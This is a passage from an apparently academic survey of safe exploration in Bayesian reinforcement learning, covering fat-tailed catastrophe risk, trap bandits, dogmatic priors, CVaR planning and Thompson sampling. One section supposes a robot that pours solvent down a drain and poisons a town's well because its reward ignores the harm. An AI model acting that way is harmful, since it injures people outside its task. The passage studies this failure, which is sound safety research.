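which is finite. But suppose that society has to estimate the spread from n past observations. A Bayesian averages over all the values that s might have, and the average of many normal distributions of different widths is no longer normal. It is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. A normal distribution gives a result more than six standard deviations below the mean a probability of one in a billion. The Student-t distribution that comes from eleven observations gives the corresponding range about one in 15,000.

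As the logarithm of C falls, the value of an extra unit of C grows exponentially. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks faster than this value grows, so the worst futures add little to the average value of that unit. The tail of a Student-t distribution shrinks only as a power law, so worse futures add more and more, and the average is infinite. It remains infinite after any finite number of observations.

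Weitzman's theorem puts a floor under consumption, so his case does not rest on the infinity. He ties the floor to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, if society would pay a hundred times yearly consumption for each unit of probability, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If it would pay a thousand times, the floor is about 0.1%. Under the theorem, for any number of observations and any prior for s that falls off like a power of s, the average grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. A prior that falls off faster keeps the average finite, but the size of the average then depends on which prior is chosen.

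If the floor is fixed, the average approaches its true value with enough data. But the amount of data needed depends on how low the floor is, and observations of ordinary years provide very little evidence about that.

The exact Bayesian agent in the running example has the same difficulty, even though its rewards are bounded and nothing in its calculation can become infinite. Suppose a failure brings a permanent penalty of D per step, and the chance that D exceeds x is 1/√x up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, the average penalty is 199, and the agent should accept at most a 0.25% chance of failure. With a ceiling of a million, the average is 1,999, and the limit is 0.025%. If the agent then sees records of 50 past failures, there is a 60% chance that none of them reached 10,000, in which case the records favour neither ceiling. The risk it should accept then differs tenfold depending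 on the ceiling, which comes entirely from its prior.

William Nordhaus concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He explained why in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of its arrival, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

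The theorem also holds only if the uncertain quantity has no upper limit, so any firm limit removes the infinity. For the climate, this quantity is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus derives a limit of about 12 °C from a 400,000-year ice-core record. This estimate is a safe upper bound because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two in the ice overstates how strongly the gas drives temperature.

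Nordhaus then examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see whether disasters become rarer faster than they become worse. The *Pareto parameter* measures how quickly they become rarer. If it is 3, halving the level to which consumption sinks makes the disaster 2³ = 8 times rarer. He estimates it at 4.2 for all falls above roughly 15%, and at 2.4, with a margin of 0.75, for falls above 70%. He calculates that with a parameter of 3, the theorem would require η to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

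That last step sets the threshold for η too high by one. He uses the condition for expected utility to be infinite, but Weitzman's theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption, which grows by a factor of 2^η each time consumption halves. The average of that value is already infinite when η equals the Pareto parameter, which is about 2.4 on the estimate for the worst disasters. Weitzman's own figure for η is 2. The gap is small, and the observations at the far end of the tail all come from one country, Liberia, so the historical data neither establish nor comfortably rule out a tail fat enough for the theorem.

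Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the general objection by arguing that capping the losses or trimming the tail replaces infinity with a large finite number that depends on exactly how one caps or trims. He and Nordhaus disagreed about the tail even though they had the same evidence. Weitzman had averaged the upper ends of 22 published estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objected that independent studies should be pooled, which narrows the range. Weitzman replied that the studies are more like rival models than repeated measurements of one thing, a disagreement that the data also cannot settle.

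His reply also gives a clear example of how wrong generalisation may make an estimated loss too small. Standard climate-economic models fit a curve to the damage from mild warming and extend it to extreme warming. Almost any curve fits the mild range. Suppose that 2 °C of warming costs 1% of consumption. If damage grows with the square of the temperature, 10 °C costs 25%. If it grows with the cube, 10 °C costs 125%, which exceeds total consumption. The models usually use the square, and Weitzman saw no better reason for this than familiarity and convenience.

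Nordhaus suggested that society could wait to see how bad things became and then correct its course. This works when pollution clears quickly. But Weitzman roughly estimates that 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a hundred years and 20% after a thousand, so by the time society learns from the data that its prior was wrong, it may be too late to undo what it has done.

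Nordhaus was right that the infinity comes from special assumptions. He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include a decision. If nothing can stop an asteroid, the size of the loss has no bearing on what to do. But he agreed that it is extremely hard to establish how likely the worst outcomes are, since this means projecting far outside all experience. That difficulty is what matters for an agent deciding whether to make a trial that could prevent or cause such an outcome.

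### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues directly tested what happens when an agent has the wrong prior probability of catastrophe. Their bandit has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. Each run takes place in a world that is either safe or risky. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000.

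The experiment compared three agents. The greedy Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the higher expected immediate reward. A second Bayesian agent uses Thompson sampling. The third, an *infra-Bayesian* agent, assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky, and it pulls the arm that does best in the worse of those two cases. The experimenters varied the true proportion of risky worlds and the Bayesian agents' prior probability of being in one. They measured regret against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world, using each pull's expected reward rather than the reward it happened to give.

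| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
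| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the greedy Bayesian agent with a correct prior did exactly as well as the agent built for the worst case. With a prior that gave a 1% chance of a world being risky, its catastrophe rate in the same worlds rose from 4% to 65%. Thompson sampling made little difference, although it occasionally acts as if the world were risky.

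The published regrets in the table also allow inferences about the length of a run and the chance of catastrophe per pull. In a safe world, pulling the worse arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step, and the highest regret there is 40, so a run seems to last 100 steps. Where 99% of worlds are risky, every regret but one is a whole multiple of 9.6, which suggests that each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to regret on average. The exception, 609.6, is 63.5 times that amount, which can happen when a median averages the two middle runs. Each pull also gains 0.4 in ordinary reward, so the average loss from catastrophe is 10 per pull. A catastrophe loses 1000, so its chance must be 1% per pull. The catastrophe rates fit this, since an agent that pulled the trap on all 100 steps would have at least one catastrophe 63% of the time.

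If the agent knows which arm has the higher reward and believes that the world is risky with probability q, choosing that arm gains 0.4 and loses 10q on average. The two are equal at q = 4%, so a prior of 1% was too low to keep a greedy agent out of the trap. A prior of 5% would have kept it away once it had found out which arm was which, even though 5% is also far from the true 99%.

Greedy and Thompson sampling agents don't plan ahead, so neither is an exact Bayesian agent. But exact planning would not have prevented the harm from the wrong prior. An agent can only learn whether the world is risky by pulling the trap, so one that values information has, if anything, more reason to pull it. Over 100 steps, an exact agent that planned to stop at the first catastrophe would pull the trap even if it assigned a probability of up to about 6% to the world being risky.

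The agent could plan to stop after a catastrophe because the catastrophe did not end the run. A reward of −1000 never occurs in a safe world, so a Bayesian agent that receives one knows its world is unsafe and can switch to the other arm. The loss is huge but leaves the agent able to act, so it meets only half of the definition of catastrophe used here. Ending the run would have lowered the total by at most another 30, because the other arm gives a reward of 0.3 per step.

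The bottom rows show the downside of preparing for the worst. When only 1% of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent nearly always pulls the arm with the lower reward, so its median regret is 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent. These medians leave out the Bayesian agent's rare disasters, but if one run in a hundred takes place in a risky world and has a regret of about 610, the agent's average regret is still only about 6.5. The calibration argument predicts this for an agent whose prior is right.

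All the agents had the trap among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests the effect of giving the trap too small a probability, not of leaving it out. Considering the worst case protects an agent only from the cases it considers. An infra-Bayesian agent whose designer had never thought of the trap would have pulled the higher-reward arm like the other agents.

### Fear that nothing corrects

An agent's prior can also include a catastrophe that does not exist. Suppose that 60% of untested options are good and failure is recoverable, but the agent believes that only 5% are good. It stays with the safe option and earns 5, when it could have averaged 7.8. Because it never tries the other options, it never learns that its prior was wrong.

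Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even optimal learners may never discover the true probability of an outcome, because at some point looking for it stops being worthwhile. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) adds that the errors tend towards overestimating the probability of bad, unlikely outcomes. This is probably because an agent that underestimates a danger keeps exposing itself to it and collects the evidence that corrects the estimate, while one that overestimates the danger stops and keeps its estimate. This also happens to agents with a correct prior, even though their choices are still the best on average.

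When failure is permanent, the first half of that explanation no longer holds. An agent that underestimates the danger may not survive to correct its estimate, so neither error reliably corrects itself. The two errors still differ in how much the agent can lose. In the running example, an agent that overestimates the danger loses at most the 5 units that a good option would have added. An agent that underestimates it can lose 5 units if failure gives no reward, and 105 if failure gives −10 per step.

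Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes an agent follow any chosen computable policy π because it wrongly fears what will happen if it deviates. They call this the *dogmatic prior*, by analogy with religious dogma obeyed for fear of hell. Let ξ be an ordinary prior of the kind AIXI uses, which gives some probability to every computable environment, and scale values to lie between 0 and 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior puts weight 1/(1 + ε) on ν and ε/(1 + ε) on ξ, where ε is a small number.

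Suppose that the agent has followed π so far. Three facts then settle what it does next.

- Everything the agent has seen was equally likely under ν and under ξ, since the two differ only after a departure from π. The weights are therefore the same as at the start.
- Carrying on with π has the same value under both. Call it V.
- Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

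As long as V is greater than ε, the agent follows π. It then sees another observation that both components predicted equally well, and is back in the same position.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and π is the policy of always choosing the safe option, which has a scaled value of 0.5. The agent is 91% sure that any departure from π leads to hell, so departing is worth at most 0.09 to it. If the untested option is good, the agent forgoes half of the available reward forever. More experience will not correct its belief, because it could discover the mistake only by trying the option it avoids.

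This prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one. It therefore meets the usual requirement that the truth be among the hypotheses, but this does not help the agent. The change to the original prior is also not very large, since with ε = 0.1 every environment keeps at least one eleventh of its former probability. In pure prediction, where the learner sees every outcome whatever it guesses, a change of that size would add only a limited number of mistakes, but an agent that chooses what to observe has no such guarantee.

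Fear of catastrophe can also make an agent reckless, because the theorem holds for any computable policy π whose value is more than ε. Let π be the policy of always taking the reward of 0.6 with its 2% risk of permanent failure, which has a scaled value of about 0.2. With ε = 0.1, a dogmatic agent will keep taking that risk until it fails, after 50 pulls on average, because it believes the safe option leads to catastrophe. Leike and Hutter give milder examples. An agent can get stuck on any arm of a bandit that gives some reward. In a game of predicting bits, it can follow a policy that gets only one in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

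This effect has limits. The agent stops following π once it expects π to yield ε or less, since it then has little to lose. An agent that cares only about the next reward ignores the threat. A prior confined to recoverable MDPs cannot include ν, because ν contains a trap. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent with a growing horizon ends up acting optimally in that class.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they know of no test that would exclude it and its relatives. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Requiring a language that translates easily into some standard language only makes the prior depend on the choice of standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by rating all languages on how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ratings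 do not converge.

The other remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, as BayesExp does. But BayesExp has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it cannot tell beforehand which of these beliefs are false.

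## What a correct prior does not protect against

According to the calibration argument, much of the danger of irreversible trials comes from wrong priors. If the prior is right, no policy has a higher expected reward than the Bayes-optimal one, but that policy can still carry a large chance of ruin. Also, most working systems only approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, and the reward an agent maximizes may leave out harm that people care about.

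### Accepting ruin for a small gain

In the running example with permanent failure, suppose the untested option is good with probability 0.51. Trying it then has an expected reward of 5.1, compared with 5 for the safe option, so the exact Bayesian agent tries it. The agent accepts a 49% chance of permanent failure for 2% more expected reward, even though its beliefs are correct.

Climbing is reasonable when many independent trials average out. If 100,000 robots each face a different staircase with these odds, they will almost certainly earn more in total by climbing, although about 49,000 will break. If they all depend on the same staircase, they either all succeed or all break. The exact agent climbs in both cases because it is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it maximizes only the expected total.

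The effect is stronger when such gambles are repeated. Suppose an agent can take ten in a row, each of which doubles the value of its future with probability 0.51 and otherwise reduces it to zero. Each gamble raises the expected value by 2%, so a risk-neutral agent takes all ten. Its expected value rises from 5 to about 6.1, but its chance of surviving all ten is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%.

A defender of the exact agent can reply that the designer chose how much failure matters. If permanent failure is worse than earning nothing, the reward should reflect this, and a penalty of 10 per step would raise the trial threshold to 0.955. This reply is fair if the designer can work out the right penalty. Another remedy is to keep the same rewards and change what the agent maximizes.

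### Planning for the worst cases

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) replaces the expected total with its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average total over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 1, this is the ordinary expected value. With α = 0.2, the agent considers only the worst fifth of cases. In the example with p = 0.51, that fifth is all failures, so the trial is worth 0 and the agent stays with the safe option.

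CVaR also equals the lowest expected value that an imaginary adversary could produce by changing the probabilities. The adversary may multiply the probability of any course of events by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. Rigter and colleagues show that the adversary can make both bad environments and bad luck within each environment more likely, so an agent that maximizes CVaR guards against its uncertainty about which environment it is in as well as against chance.

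This gives a simple formula for the trial threshold. As before, let G be the gain from a good option and L the loss from a bad one. A risk-neutral agent accepts a probability of failure of up to G/(G + L). An agent that maximizes CVaR accepts only α times as much, so its threshold is

1 − αG/(G + L).

| Fraction α | Failure recoverable | Failure permanent, 0 per step | Failure permanent, −10 per step |
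|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 0.818 | 0.9 | 0.991 |
| 0.03 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

CVaR discourages harmless exploration along with the dangerous kind, which is a serious drawback. In the first column, an agent with α = 0.2 refuses a recoverable trial with a 50% chance of success, although it could gain 5 and lose only 0.5. This happens because CVaR cuts the acceptable probability of failure by the same factor whether the agent would lose one step or its whole future.

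It also gives limited protection against a wrong prior. An agent with α = 0.2 would refuse an irreversible trial if it wrongly put the chance of success at 60%, but not if it wrongly put it at 95%. If the prior gives a catastrophe zero probability, the adversary can't raise that probability, because it can only multiply the probabilities in the prior.

### What risk aversion gained in experiments

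Rigter and colleagues tested their planner on two tasks and drew the true environment for each episode from the agent's prior, so the prior was correct by construction. They compared the planner with BAMCP, which approximates the policy with the highest expected value.

In the first task, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 units on each of six rounds. It does not know its probability of winning, but the mean under its prior is 10/11. In the second, a car crosses a road network without knowing how fast traffic moves on each type of road. It earns 80 for reaching its destination, minus the travel time. The table gives average returns over 2,000 episodes.

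| Task | Planner | All episodes | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Expected value | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Betting | CVaR, α = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Betting | CVaR, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.98 |
| Driving | Expected value | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Driving | CVaR, α = 0.2 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Driving | CVaR, α = 0.03 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

The expected-value planner lost all its money in at least 3% of the betting episodes, even with a correct prior. The planner with α = 0.03 avoided this by hardly betting at all, which reduced its average return by more than 80%. No plan that involves betting does better at this level, because the agent loses its first bet one time in eleven, so the worst 3% of cases would all start with a loss. The trade-off was better in the driving task, where setting α = 0.03 raised the average return in the worst 3% of episodes from 5.6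 to 23.5 and lowered the overall average by about 40%.

The betting task also shows why a risk-averse agent must account for its uncertainty about the odds. Rigter and colleagues tried a planner that replaced the unknown probability of winning with its average of 10/11. At α = 0.03 it still lost everything in the worst 3% of episodes, because it underestimated the chance of a losing streak. The agent would lose two bets in a row 0.8% of the time if the probability of winning were exactly 10/11, but it does so 5% of the time under the actual prior, because an agent that has lost once is more likely to be in a game with poor odds.

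The method is computationally intensive, taking about 256 seconds per episode in the driving task at α = 0.03, compared with 74 for BAMCP. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle complex priors or large problems.

### Later work on risk-averse planning

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) simplifies the calculation by applying CVaR to each step's cost instead of the total, so existing planners can use it without modification. According to the paper, this may underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs on different steps are strongly correlated. A trap is an extreme case of this correlation. In the running example, each step in the failed state costs only 0.5 more than the safe option, but together the steps cost 5 more.

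Some risk measures are incompatible with step-by-step planning. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, work out which ones are compatible when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a risk measure to a posterior learned from a fixed batch of data, so the question of whether to make a dangerous trial to get more data does not arise.

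*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns as it acts. It bounds the agent's average regret in the worst cases, under the prior that makes the problem hardest. But the agent starts afresh after each episode, so a trap can ruin only the episode in which it occurs.

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents an agent designed to be cautious at first and explore more later. The agent rates each action by a quantile of its value under the posterior. It starts with a low quantile, which emphasizes the bad possibilities, and gradually raises it, especially for actions it has rarely taken. The paper proves that the agent's regret per step, averaged over the prior, approaches zero.

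That schedule could be disastrous in the irreversible example. With p = 0.2, the trial's value is 0 at any quantile up to 0.8 and 10 above it. Once its quantile rose past 0.8, the agent would try an option that fails four times in five, having learned nothing new about it while waiting. Song and colleagues separate their problem from safe exploration for a related reason. They address the risk of acting on poor estimates, which shrinks as data accumulate, but an agent gets no data about an untested option until it tries that option.

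### How Thompson sampling finds the trap

The calibration argument also assumes that the agent computes the Bayes-optimal policy, which is rarely feasible. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, call the exact calculation intractable for all but the simplest problems. They favour Thompson sampling, which plans for one sampled environment at a time.

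Suppose failure is permanent and the agent's prior is correct at p = 0.2. The exact agent never tries the option and earns 5. A Thompson sampling agent that draws a new environment on every step has a 20% chance each time of drawing the one where the option is good, in which case it tries the option. Otherwise it takes the safe option, learns nothing, and draws again with the same odds. The chance that it still hasn't tried the option is about 11% after ten steps and 1% after twenty, and approaches zero as the steps continue. When it does try the option, it has an 80% chance of failing permanently.

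Let W be the value of this policy. With probability 0.2 the agent makes a trial worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, and with probability 0.8 it earns 0.5 and faces the same situation one step later. So

W = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.9W),

which gives W = 0.8/0.28, or about 2.86. In the recoverable example, the same policy is worth about 5.43, only slightly less than the Bayes-optimal 5.6. A method that is nearly optimal when mistakes are recoverable loses more than two-fifths of the attainable value when they are not.

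Sampling a new policy less often delays the failure but does not prevent it. The agent in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) follows each sampled policy for a whole effective horizon. If it keeps to each policy for 44 steps, its value rises to about 4.4, because the trial usually comes later and is discounted more. The agent still fails permanently 80% of the time.

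Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling can come arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal value if one of the environments it can draw is the average of all the others. Suppose the agent gives this average environment 99% of the weight. The risky option has only a 0.2 probability of being good there, so the agent chooses the safe option on nearly every draw. Its chance of trying the risky option falls to 0.2% per step, and the agent's value rises to 4.94. But if it runs for long enough, it will still try the risky option, with the same 80% chance of permanent failure.

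A sampled environment contains no uncertainty about whether the option is good. In the example, the average value of the sampled environments is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, which only an agent that already knew the truth could achieve. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the general effect, in which Thompson sampling produces optimistic values in the parts of an environment the agent knows least about.

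For the same reason, the agent will not give up reward to gain information. Suppose it could spend one step, without reward, on an inspection that reveals whether the option is good. The exact agent would inspect, because the inspection is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A Thompson sampling agent never inspects, because it acts as if the environment it drew were the true one, and in either environment the inspection only wastes a step. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which an agent searches a branching tree for a goal. The Bayes-optimal policy takes a penalty of 0.1 to sense where the goal is, then earns 100 in every episode. Thompson sampling never uses the sensor, and its disadvantage grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

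In the grid experiment by Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling explored until it fell into a trap, even though its prior did not underestimate how common traps were. Each agent began by giving every square a one-in-four chance of being a trap, when the true figure was one in five. Each trap gave a reward of −30 forever, compared with at most 1 per step from a good square.

### Why optimism fails in the same way

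Optimistic algorithms such as R-MAX assume the best about untested options and, as *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) explains, rely on being able to avoid the bad ones afterwards. In the irreversible example, an optimistic agent tries the option at once because no data rules out the good case. With p = 0.2, this policy is worth 2, even less than Thompson sampling, and again fails 80% of the time. The agent would do the same even if only one option in a thousand were good.

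Optimism can fail even without a trap. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes optimistic algorithms that assign large rewards to unseen states and keep trying to reach them, although no policy can. Their regret grows linearly with time.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a stronger result for an agent that can abstain. In each round the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which gives a reward of 0, or acts, which gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The reward for acting can fall by up to L for each unit of distance from a familiar situation. If the average distance is infinite, there are rewards for which any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. For example, if acting at distance x gives 1 − Lx, the average loss from the first action alone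 is infinite. Randomizing does not help, because the proof also works if the algorithm acts in the first round with some fixed positive probability.

Algorithms such as Thompson sampling have good theoretical guarantees only where mistakes are recoverable. The regret bound in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017), for example, covers *weakly communicating* MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to any state it could keep visiting. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object that this kind of assumption lets algorithms "cheerfully try all possible behaviors".

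A correct prior therefore protects an agent only if its planning properly accounts for what follows a failure. Approximate planning can still lead to the right choice. An agent that looks only one step ahead picks the safe option in the irreversible example with p = 0.2, because that option gives 0.5 and the trial gives 0.2 on average. But the same agent would accept a 2% risk of losing its whole future to get a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

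### When the reward leaves out the harm

Suppose a robot has to dispose of waste solvent. It can send the solvent for treatment, which earns it 0.5 per step, or pour it down a drain, which is faster and earns it 1. The drain has a 60% chance of leading to a town's well. If it does, the first pour poisons the well permanently and does harm equivalent to −10 per step, or −100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Counting the harm, pouring is worth 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50 on average and treatment is worth 5.

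If the robot's reward measures only how much solvent it clears, it gets 10 for pouring whether or not the solvent poisons the well, so it pours even if it knows exactly where the drain leads.

| Does the reward count the harm? | Believed chance of poisoning the well | Agent's estimate for pouring | Agent's choice | Average result, harm included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | −50 | Treatment | 5 |
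| Yes | 1% | 9 | Drain | −50 |
| No | 1% | 10 | Drain | −50 |
| No | 60% | 10 | Drain | −50 |

Correcting an agent's beliefs prevents a harm if its reward accounts for that harm, but has no effect otherwise. To tell wrong beliefs from a wrong reward, a designer can give the agent the true probabilities and check whether it still chooses the harmful action. If it does, its planning or its reward is at fault, and if its planning is exact, the fault must be in the reward.

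An agent can also misjudge the size of its own loss, but that is still an error of belief. If it expects a failure to yield a reward of 0 per step and receives −10, the observation shows that its forecast was wrong. The robot that poisons the well, by contrast, receives the reward it predicted, so its experience gives it no reason to change.

More information can make matters worse. Suppose the robot uses the treatment plant because it wrongly thinks the drain is blocked. A free test that shows the drain is clear raises the robot's own value from 5 to 10 but lowers the average result, with the harm included, from 5 to −50. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which applies only to what the agent maximizes, here the amount of solvent cleared. Risk aversion does not help either. Pouring the solvent down the drain gives the robot a value of 10 in every case, so the CVaR of pouring is 10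 at every level, and even the most cautious planner would choose it.

Theoretical work on catastrophe often assumes that the reward is right. Liaw and Plaut distinguish between making safety part of the reward, so that an agent that causes a disaster cannot earn much, and imposing a separate constraint, such as a limit on how likely the agent is to poison the well. Such a constraint would stop the robot if it knew where the drain led, however large its reward for clearing solvent. But a designer who overlooked the well when writing the reward may also overlook it when writing the constraints.

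One could defend the focus on priors by making the agent uncertain about the reward itself. Suppose the robot assigns probability w to poisoning the well counting as harm. Pouring then has an expected value of 10 − 60w, and the robot chooses treatment if w is above 1/12. This turns part of the reward problem into a problem of belief, but only if the robot's prior includes the right account of harm and gives it enough weight. The robot would also need evidence from people about which account is right, because the reward it receives for clearing solvent would be the same under all of them.

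## Pessimism and asking a mentor

Evidence from people can correct an agent's beliefs about danger as well as its beliefs about reward. If an agent's prior may be wrong about catastrophes, its designer can let it ask a *mentor*, a trusted person or system that chooses or reveals an action on request. The agent can then learn about a dangerous option without trying it. The designer can also make the agent pessimistic, so that it judges each plan by the lowest value that any of several plausible models assigns to it, instead of by the average.

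### The worst of the plausible models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that plans for the worst plausible case. At each step, the agent selects environments in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those environments is highest.

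In the running example with permanent failure, the untested option is good in one environment and bad in the other. If the agent gives the good environment a probability p of 0.6 and β is 0.95, it keeps both environments. It then chooses the safe option, which is worth 5 in both, because the untested option is worth 0 in the bad environment. It tries the untested option only if p is above 0.95, because it then keeps only the good environment. The threshold is the same if failure is recoverable, because a bad trial is then worth 4.5, still less than 5. Like the CVaR planner, the pessimistic agent refuses harmless trials along with dangerous ones.

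The pessimistic agent can also take risks that the exact Bayesian agent declines. If p is 0.97 and failure brings −100 per step forever, the trial is worth 9.7 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3 on average, so the exact agent declines it. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 ignores the 3% chance of failure and goes ahead. A designer concerned about rare but very large losses therefore has to set β very close to 1.

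Unlike the exact Bayesian agent's choice, the pessimistic agent's choice depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. If a single environment contains an option that works at random with probability 0.6, the pessimistic agent averages over the outcomes, values the trial at 6 and tries the option.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers catastrophes the designer never thought of. Let E be any event that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory, such as the robot pouring solvent down a drain. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an imaginary one that matches μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

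Until E happens, both environments predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, c. If β is high enough for the agent to keep μ_E among its plausible environments, an action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses a different action or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

Leike and Hutter built their dogmatic prior from the same kind of imaginary hell. Their hell had to have most of the prior probability to control the agent, whereas μ_E only has to be among the environments the agent keeps. The mentor can also remove the agent's fear of E, because if the mentor causes E and rewards continue, the agent knows that μ_E is false.

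The chance that the agent ever causes E before it has a precedent is at most

(1 − β)/(c w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, β has to be 0.999995 to bring this limit down to 1%. At β = 0.95 the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control can raise w. It does not raise c, which depends on how much probability the designer's prior gives to the imaginary hell.

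The theorem also applies to good events. An agent that avoids an unprecedented explosion will, for the same reason, avoid using a new and better medicine until the mentor has tried it.

To decide when to ask the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the reward that policy would earn in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The draw resembles Thompson sampling, but the agent uses it only to decide whether to hand over control, so an optimistic draw leads it to ask the mentor instead of experimenting itself.

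Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks the mentor less and less often, and that in the limit its value is at least the mentor's. In their example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, and the agent does better than the mentor by learning to take the better action more than half the time. These results assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Cohen and Hutter do not offer a practical algorithm for complex environments.

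### Averaging some uncertainties and not others

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent whose designer can choose where it applies worst-case reasoning. The agent averages over uncertainties for which the designer has trustworthy probabilities and assumes the worst case for the rest, which economists call *Knightian* uncertainty.

Suppose two inspectors disagree about the untested option, and the agent has no basis for weighing one against the other. The first gives it a 70% chance of being good and the second 55%. If failure is permanent, the trial is worth 7 by the first estimate and 5.5 by the second. Even the lower figure is above 5, so the agent tries the option. If the second inspector had said 40%, the lower figure would be 4 and the agent would decline. If the agent had no usable probabilities, the worst case would be certain failure, so it would never try the option.

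Aryal and colleagues tested the rule on two arms whose chances of paying 1 can change at every step. The first arm's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It does not switch even if the first arm pays better for a long time, because the first arm's chance might drop once it switches. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over these ranges also picks the second arm, but one whose prior favours the first arm does not.

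A simple worst-case rule can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose a robot's world is either A or B, it has no probabilities for the two, and its job depends on a fair coin toss. After heads, it can choose a safe task with a reward of 0.5 or an untested one with a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. After tails, it has no choice and gets 0 in A and 1 in B. Before the toss, planning to take the untested task gives an average reward of 0.5 in either world, while planning to take the safe task gives 0.25 in A and 0.75 in B. The worst-case rule therefore favours the untested task. But after heads, the worst case is 0 for the untested task and 0.5 for the safe one, so the robot switches to the safe task.

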